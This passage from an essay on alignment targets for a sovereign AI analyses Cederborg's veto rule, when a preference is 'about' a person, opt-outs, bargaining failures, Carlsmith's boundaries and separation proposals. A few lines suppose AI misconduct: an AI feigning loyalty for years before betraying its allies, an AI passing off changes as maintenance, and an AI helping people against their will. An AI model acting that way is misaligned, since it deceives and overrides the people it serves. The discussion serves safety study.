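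That deals with the threat, but Cederborg then argued that no plan would be left to choose. In the example, two men, Gregg and Jeff, each regard the other as a heretic. Each believes that a powerful AI must punish heretics, and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Gregg would therefore prefer no AI to one that spares Jeff, while Jeff would be worse off with an AI that punishes him. Even an AI that does nothing fails the test, because it lets both men go unpunished. Two such people in a population of billions are enough to make every possible plan fail. Critch hoped to find a fallback position, based on boundaries, that everyone could be presumed to accept, but Cederborg thinks two such people rule that out too.

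A reader wondered whether the AI could win the fanatics' consent by compensating them. Suppose it can bake 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who minds each cake that a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets 11 and the heretics get one each, he is still two cakes better off, and everybody gains. Cederborg answered that some people would not accept any compensation. The reader then proposed comparing each plan with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that Gregg could not complain about its mere existence. Cederborg replied that another fanatic might excuse an AI that never acts but condemn one that acts and spares heretics. The reader found this second fanatic less convincing but agreed that the argument defeats Davidad's original baseline.

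It is hard to know how many people are like Gregg. The reader mentioned survey results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, and most of these people would probably choose the cake, but the argument requires only two who wouldn't.

The argument has less force against Davidad's original version. He asked for plans as close as possible to the ideal, so he could still pick the nearest one if no plan was perfect. He also wanted to judge plans both by people's own standards and by an impersonal measure of well-being, and on the impersonal measure Gregg may lose very little when the AI spares Jeff. But a plan that only comes close to the ideal can make some people worse off, and they could not veto it.

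Under Cederborg's rule, Jeff vetoes Gregg's preference for punishing him. Gregg will hate the result. Cederborg thinks he should, and suggests making Gregg's disapproval a requirement for any acceptable AI, since an AI that pleased Gregg would be horrific for most people. An AI that tortured everyone, including Gregg, would also meet this requirement. Cederborg uses the example to explain his claim that his veto rule is necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

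### When is a preference about Steve?

"About Steve" has to mean something narrower than "affects Steve", or the new veto would have all the problems of the old one. Cederborg admits that the requirement is underspecified. Checking for Steve's name wouldn't work, because a fanatic could ask the AI to punish whoever lives at Steve's address.

A better test might be to imagine two futures that differ only in what Steve is like or what happens to him. A preference is about Steve if it favours one of them over the other. "Everyone should live simply" is about him, because it favours the future in which he gives up his yacht. A preference for a cooler planet isn't about him, because two equally cool futures satisfy it equally, whatever happens to him.

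| Preference | Whom is it about? | Who else can strike it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The brother wants his sister to refuse the treatment | His sister | She can, unless it counts as concern for her |
| Ana wants a cooler planet | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| Ben wants free bread for himself | Ben | Nobody |
| Gregg wants the AI to punish heretics | Every heretic | Any heretic |
| Ines wants everyone to live simply | Everyone | Anyone, unless it counts as concern for them |
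| A suitor wants a woman to marry him | The suitor and the woman | The woman |

The test handles Nozick's suitors well. The woman can strike out each man's preference for marrying her, but his rivals can't, however heartbroken they are. Gregg also can't get around the test by insisting that he cares only about having a righteous AI. If he would prefer a future in which the AI punishes Jeff to one that is otherwise the same, his preference is about Jeff.

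General preferences are harder to handle because, as the rule stands, a single objector could veto "everyone should live simply" for the whole world. The designers could split this preference into 8 billion, one about each person. Steve could then veto the one about him and keep his yacht, and the AI could still encourage simplicity among people who approved.

Cederborg doesn't think borderline cases matter much, because he wants to use the requirement to reject designs that clearly fail it. That is reasonable when people are choosing between designs, but an AI that had to follow the rule would need to classify every preference it came across.

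### Who decides what is good for him?

The rule lets the AI count any preference that expresses concern for Steve's well-being, whether or not he approves. This is a serious problem for the man who refuses surgery. His family and any number of strangers may want him to get well, and the AI could count all of their preferences against his. The self-regarding veto would let him block the operation, but this rule doesn't let him exclude those preferences. So it protects people from an AI that aims to harm them, but not from one that aims to help them against their will.

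The patient's brother is a harder case. He believes that the treatment endangers his sister's soul, so he wants it stopped out of concern for her well-being as he understands it. An inquisitor could say the same about burning a heretic. If people may judge their own motives, the rule allows the preferences of anyone convinced that he means well. If Steve is the judge, the concern clause is redundant, because he could already withhold his approval. If the AI is the judge, it decides which of its own goals Steve may refuse. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading to exclude torture, which seems right, but common sense is much less clear about surgery.

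The designers could drop the clause about concern and count only preferences that Steve would approve of. This would help the man and the patient. But a baby can't approve of anything, so somebody would have to judge what it would approve of. Relying on what someone would approve of is a problem with adults too. In the parliament, Steve's delegate speaks for what Steve would want if he were better informed, and might accept an operation that Steve himself refuses. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* warns that we know very little about what to expect from a superintelligent version of a human.

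### Malice, means and side effects

Suppose Dave's neighbour wants peace and quiet. That preference is about the neighbour, so Dave can't veto it, and the AI could satisfy it by changing Dave so that he stops cracking his knuckles. Cederborg's example avoids this problem by stipulating that changing Dave serves no further purpose, but a real neighbour who wants Dave changed usually has a further purpose. The doctrine of double effect, which forbids harm as a means as well as harm as an end, would protect Dave more than a veto over goals does.

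The same gap is also useful. A burglar can veto other people's preference for seeing him behind bars, but not a homeowner's preference for keeping her own jewellery. The AI can therefore still lock the burglar out, but it can use the same freedom against Dave.

The rule also doesn't protect people from side effects. The farmers can't strike out other people's preference for a cooler planet, nor can the baker strike out her customers' preference for free bread. Someone might even want the AI to pave the whole Earth as a monument, a preference that is about nobody but would kill everyone if fulfilled. If the delegates still bargained as if a lottery might make this person dictator, they would have to make concessions to him, much as they did to the fanatics. The rule itself would not stop him, though he might not get far because the AI would also count everyone's preference for staying alive.

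Some readers doubted that designers should be working on such rules. One wanted to prevent anyone from building a sovereign AI, and preferred powerful tools under a democratic world government. Cederborg agreed that prevention should come first, and said this was his main reason for looking for necessary features, since a team that noticed its design lacked one might abandon the project. He compared such findings to a bulletproof vest, which people wear to a gunfight even though it can't win the fight or stop a bullet to the head. Another reader thought developers would choose an AI that followed their instructions. Cederborg answered that they might still build a sovereign AI afterwards, which is the order Arbital recommends.

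Designers could use both kinds of veto. A veto over actions that touch a person's body or mind would protect Dave and the man who refuses surgery. A veto over goals would guard against hostile plans that nobody had thought to forbid. The farmers would still have no say over the cooling plan unless the first veto also covered their harvests, and then a hundred million of them could block it.

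## Making actions affect fewer people: opt-outs, shields and separation

Every definition so far treats the AI's action as fixed and identifies the people it affects. A capable AI could also redesign the action to affect fewer people. If railway noise gives Ana a veto, the AI might run the line through a tunnel under her house, which would remove her grounds for a veto.

### Actions that come apart

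Suppose the AI offers all 8 billion people a drug that prevents dementia, and 1% refuse it. If the whole programme counts as one action, any of those 80 million people can veto it, and nobody gets the drug. If each person's dose counts as a separate action, then under the same definition of "affects", the 80 million go without and the other 7.92 billion are protected from dementia.

In the earlier notation, an action a can be split for person i if the AI has another version of it, a₋ᵢ, such that

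- E_i(a₋ᵢ) ∩ D_i is empty, so i has no veto over the new version, and
- nobody else has a veto over a₋ᵢ who didn't already have one over a.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If the AI moves the railway away from Ana's house, the railway may run past someone else's, and that person now has a veto. The new plan should also keep most of the benefit for everybody else, which isn't always possible. If an epidemic dies out only when 90% of people are immune, a vaccination programme can exempt the first few people who object with little harm to everyone else, but it can't end the epidemic once more than a tenth of the population opts out.

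Opting out also doesn't always leave a person unaffected. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), recalls that when he was on a diet, colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he ate them even though he was free not to. He makes the same point about tobacco billboards, which force nobody to smoke but lead more people to do it. An AI's offers could be much harder to resist than doughnuts. And if nearly everyone took a drug that doubled their memory, those who refused might no longer be able to get a job.

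### Exemptions and shields in the three cases

| | Exempt the objector | Shield the objector | Give the objector a separate place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | Yes, because the AI treats only people who agree | Hardly needed | Not needed |
| Cooling plan | No, because everyone shares one atmosphere | Partly, with piped water or greenhouses | Only somewhere sealed or simulated |
| Free factories | Customers can opt out, but the baker can't | Only by replacing her income | Perhaps a town whose people agree to go on buying from her |

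The medical treatment already affects almost no one but the patient, and the AI could remove most of its remaining effects on others, for example by building another hospital bed so that the stranger doesn't have to wait. Many externalities exist only because avoiding them costs too much, and a superintelligence could afford filters, tunnels and spare beds that people can't.

The AI can't cool the planet for the farmer on the coast and leave it warm for the Canadian. But it could pipe water to the Ugandan farmer and give the Canadian a heated greenhouse, so that neither loses any harvest. These two would then keep their veto only if the protected domain covers the weather itself, not just their harvests.

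Some farmers will refuse the greenhouse because they want to farm under an open sky or hope for a better offer. If those who refuse keep their veto, and there are a hundred million farmers, the plan has an even chance of going ahead only if each farmer's chance of refusing is no more than about one in 144 million. If the offer alone cancels the veto, the AI decides what counts as a good enough substitute for rain. A farmer who accepts comes to depend on the AI for water that used to come as rain, and under the do-nothing baseline she couldn't object if the pumps stopped.

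It may be better to pursue the plan's aims through separate measures. Sea walls, heat-tolerant crops and cooler houses would give many people much of what they want from a cooler planet, and each affects far fewer people than a change to the atmosphere. They wouldn't save some things that a cooler climate would, such as forests that are too dry, but they could go ahead while people were still arguing about the atmosphere.

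The free factories are an odd case for opt-outs because the people who can opt out aren't the ones who lose. The AI could protect the baker's trade by refusing to serve her town, but then her veto would take free bread from everyone there, not just remove her own part of the plan. Otherwise, her trade depends on neighbours choosing to keep paying for her bread.

### Bargaining with everyone at once

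In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are much more optimistic about externalities. They argue that markets governed by democracies are the best institutions for the far future, even one with superintelligent AI and settlements in space. Following Coase, they treat externalities as failures of bargaining. If bargaining cost nothing, everyone who breathes the air could negotiate with the polluters until they reached the best level of pollution. AI should make bargaining cheaper by checking quality, detecting fraud, monitoring whether people keep their agreements and helping them make binding promises. It could also help governments tax externalities by measuring them better.

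They consider the objection that a vastly larger population would give each externality more victims. They call this speculative, because local effects would have to reach everyone, which they think almost never happens. Dangerous driving, for example, threatens only people nearby. The effects most likely to reach everyone are good ones, such as scientific discoveries, and the cost per person of a discovery falls as the population grows.

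This helps correct the argument that every car journey affects the whole world. A journey may change who is born on another continent, but the danger people would object to is mostly on the road. A veto limited to serious and foreseeable effects would therefore usually belong to people nearby. But "almost never" allows exceptions, such as changes to the climate, and a superintelligence is more likely than anyone else to take on projects of that size.

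Goldstein and Salib also admit that the unborn are a harder case. Prices reflect what people want now, and most people care little about those who will live in the distant future. People who expected to live for thousands of years would care more about the future, but mainly about their own. They would have selfish reasons to pay for some things that also help the unborn, such as new technology, but the unborn still couldn't refuse anything.

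A market can also have the right prices without everyone having consented. Goldstein and Salib note that bad information can prevent deals even when bargaining is easy, and that splitting ownership among too many people lets individuals hold out. Giving a veto to every person affected by a plan splits control about as finely as possible.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied proposals that need everyone's agreement when each person alone knows how much they would gain or lose. They proved that if people's gains and losses are independent of one another, then under mild conditions the chance that a worthwhile proposal passes falls to zero as the number of people grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the proposal is worthwhile.

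Suppose, for example, that the cooling plan costs each of 100 million farmers between nothing and $1,000, with losses spread evenly across that range, and brings everyone else $80 billion in total. The farmers lose $50 billion in total, so the plan could leave everyone better off if they were compensated. But the farmers, like the owners of Guidacres, have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and with so many farmers, one farmer's exaggeration will hardly change whether the plan goes ahead. To be sure that every farmer agrees, the AI would have to offer each of them $1,000. That would be $100 billion in total, which is more than the plan is worth to everyone else.

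A superintelligence could see through some of this by estimating each farmer's loss from her soil and her accounts, and nearby farmers would probably have similar losses. But to find out how much she would dislike giving up farming, it might have to learn things about her mind that she would rather keep private. The theorem doesn't rule out the dementia drug, because each person's dose needs only that person's agreement.

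People might send AI agents to bargain for them, but *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that agents negotiating in parallel can miss deals that would benefit both sides. If a dozen agents ask for a licence to the same work at once, the owner's agent may take this as a sign of high demand and raise the price, and the bargaining may never settle. A single superintelligence coordinating all the negotiations could perhaps prevent this.

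Keeping the bargain is harder, because a farmer who gives up her veto today in return for thirty years of water has to act first and trust that the water will come. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether language-model agents can write contracts that deal with this problem, and notes that human societies often rely on an outside authority to enforce promises. But there may be no authority that can hold a sovereign AI to its promises.

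Easy bargaining might not protect the baker either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI, after which those workers spend less. Suppose ten firms can each save $10 by automating one job, and each lost job reduces the firms' combined sales by $12, shared equally. A firm that automates loses only $1.20 of its own sales, so it goes ahead. When all ten do so, each saves $10 but loses $12 in sales. Workers can reduce the problem by bargaining for severance pay, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, with which the workers have no contract. Only an agreement among all ten firms would fully solve it, and each firm would gain by breaking that agreement. The paper concludes that the obstacle is the firms' incentives and would remain even if negotiation were free.

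The free factories don't quite fit this model, since one AI runs them all and isn't trying to make a profit. But the baker is in the same position as the rival firms, because she has nobody in particular to bargain with.

### Can boundaries survive better technology?

An exemption gives little protection if nobody can enforce it. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, argues that people should want AI to respect the boundaries liberal societies already recognise. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. Others may find this pointless, but he thinks it is the sect's own business, like stamp collecting or Mormonism. He calls wishes about what other people do in their own space "meddling preferences".

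A benevolent AI could easily have such preferences, because the goal of making the world as good as possible includes what happens in everybody's backyard. Carlsmith gives the example of Jim, who spends his free time drunk, watching bad television. An AI that cared only about Jim's pleasure might decide to get him into Mozart. Carlsmith would leave Jim alone, partly because he thinks other people's preferences matter in themselves. He also argues that the more differences in values we accept as reasons for force, the more we invite either violence or a world where everyone has the same values. This is a good case for a veto over what an AI does to people's bodies, minds and homes, and it doesn't depend on people choosing wisely. But it doesn't settle who should control the rain, and Carlsmith admits that it is often unclear when something becomes somebody's.

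In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes lists reasons some people doubt that boundaries like these will last, though he takes no firm position himself. Tiny robots that ignore boundaries may be much easier to build than defences against them. Cooperation may also matter less, because an AI can make more copies of itself instead of winning allies by being pleasant or sharing the spoils. An AI might also be able to pretend to be loyal for years and then betray its friends at the best moment, which few people can do.

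A benevolent superintelligence could defend people from one another's robots, so the first worry isn't decisive. But if defence were difficult, the AI might have to search every workshop for dangerous machines, and everyone whose workshop it searched would have grounds for a veto. The weaker people's boundaries are, the more often the AI has to cross them to protect anyone. The second worry applies to the AI itself. Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on the parties having roughly similar power. He thinks people and AIs may have roughly similar power during some important stages, but people facing a sovereign AI would have to rely on its values.

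Byrnes also expects that people will eventually be able to create sentient minds on a home computer. If he is right, someone could torture a thousand victims without affecting anyone outside the house. The self-regarding veto restrains only the AI, so the victims couldn't use it against their owner, but the owner could use it to stop the AI from searching the computer. Carlsmith would allow the search, since he thinks people have no more right to abuse digital minds in their own backyards than to abuse children there. The designers could write that exception into the protected domain, but the AI would then need a way to find the victims. If that meant searching every computer, people with nothing to hide would lose their privacy too.

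### What remains after separation

People who can't agree could live apart. In Alexander's essay, a wizard reveals an unknown group of islands, where like-minded people found communities under whatever rules they choose. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) goes further and suggests that superintelligent AI give each person a simulated world, so that nobody has to merge their values with anyone else's. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) likewise proposes a separate utopia for everyone, with an AI advocate acting on what each person would want. Separation would deal with many objections that come from taste, such as a neighbour's objection to Dave cracking his knuckles, because the two could live on different islands.

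But the islands still share an atmosphere, so the cooling plan would cause the same argument there as it does now. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, a central government called UniGov stops communities, by force if necessary, from emitting carbon that threatens the others. UniGov also lets each community keep out media it doesn't want, which might have helped in the doughnut example.

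Children don't choose the island where they are born. Alexander imagines a conservative Christian community in which a daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. UniGov guarantees her a free ticket out, restricts how parents may raise their children, and sends someone to teach every child about the other islands. These protections seem like the least a decent system could provide, but they require UniGov to intervene in every family, including those that moved to the islands to escape outside teachers. If the parents could veto the lessons, the daughter might never learn that she can leave.

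Leaving affects the people who stay. Some parents might move to an island with high taxes and good schools, then go home once their children have grown up. Alexander suggests that UniGov could charge them extra tax. He recognises that it would be wrong to make a daughter who leaves subsidise the community that oppressed her, so perhaps the money should go to UniGov. Yampolskiy would let people share a simulated world, with a "divorce" option. The person left behind might be heartbroken, but they shouldn't be able to forbid the divorce, just as Nozick's suitors shouldn't be able to forbid the woman's choice of husband.

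The minds created inside a private world are a worse problem. Yampolskiy would let people play a king or a villain, and suggests the other inhabitants could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. If they do have feelings, each world could have many victims. Roko's proposal bans unwanted torture and the use of one person's utopia as a weapon against another. Cederborg, commenting on it, describes how an AI advocate could follow both rules and still hurt Steve. The advocate designs OldSteve, a version of what Steve might have become, who believes he has a duty to exist and so agrees to his own creation. OldSteve suffers terribly because of how his mind works, although nobody is torturing him.

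Roko answered that Bob's advocate need not know that Steve exists, since a "cosmic block" could hide Steve from it. Cederborg replied that this would mean erasing every conversation Bob ever had about Steve, and that a clever AI might still infer Steve's existence from his effects on other people. Roko conceded that there is no clear line between harm and consent here. He thought the best test might be informed consent, backed up by a check on how much of a mind's life is miserable. This test would probably protect OldSteve, but somebody would have to look inside Bob's world to apply it.

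Separation also doesn't stop people from caring about what happens elsewhere. Roko proposed letting them block a computation in someone else's world by giving up as many resources as it would use, after which both sides' resources are destroyed. This amounts to a veto, but having to give up resources deters only people who want to keep them. Cederborg pointed out that ten people with modest needs could use the veto to kill nine people they disliked. If everyone starts with one unit of resources, the ten can give up nine of their units to shut down the nine worlds and still have a tenth of a unit each, which may be all they want.

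Finally, someone has to enforce the separation. Yampolskiy lists the security of the physical world, and the superintelligence that would run it, among the problems he leaves open. If everyone lived in a simulation, they would all depend on the same computers, and any repair that paused the machines would affect them all. If each person could veto such repairs, one person could keep everyone's world running on failing hardware. But if repairs were exempt from the veto, the AI could change anyone's world by labeling the change as maintenance.
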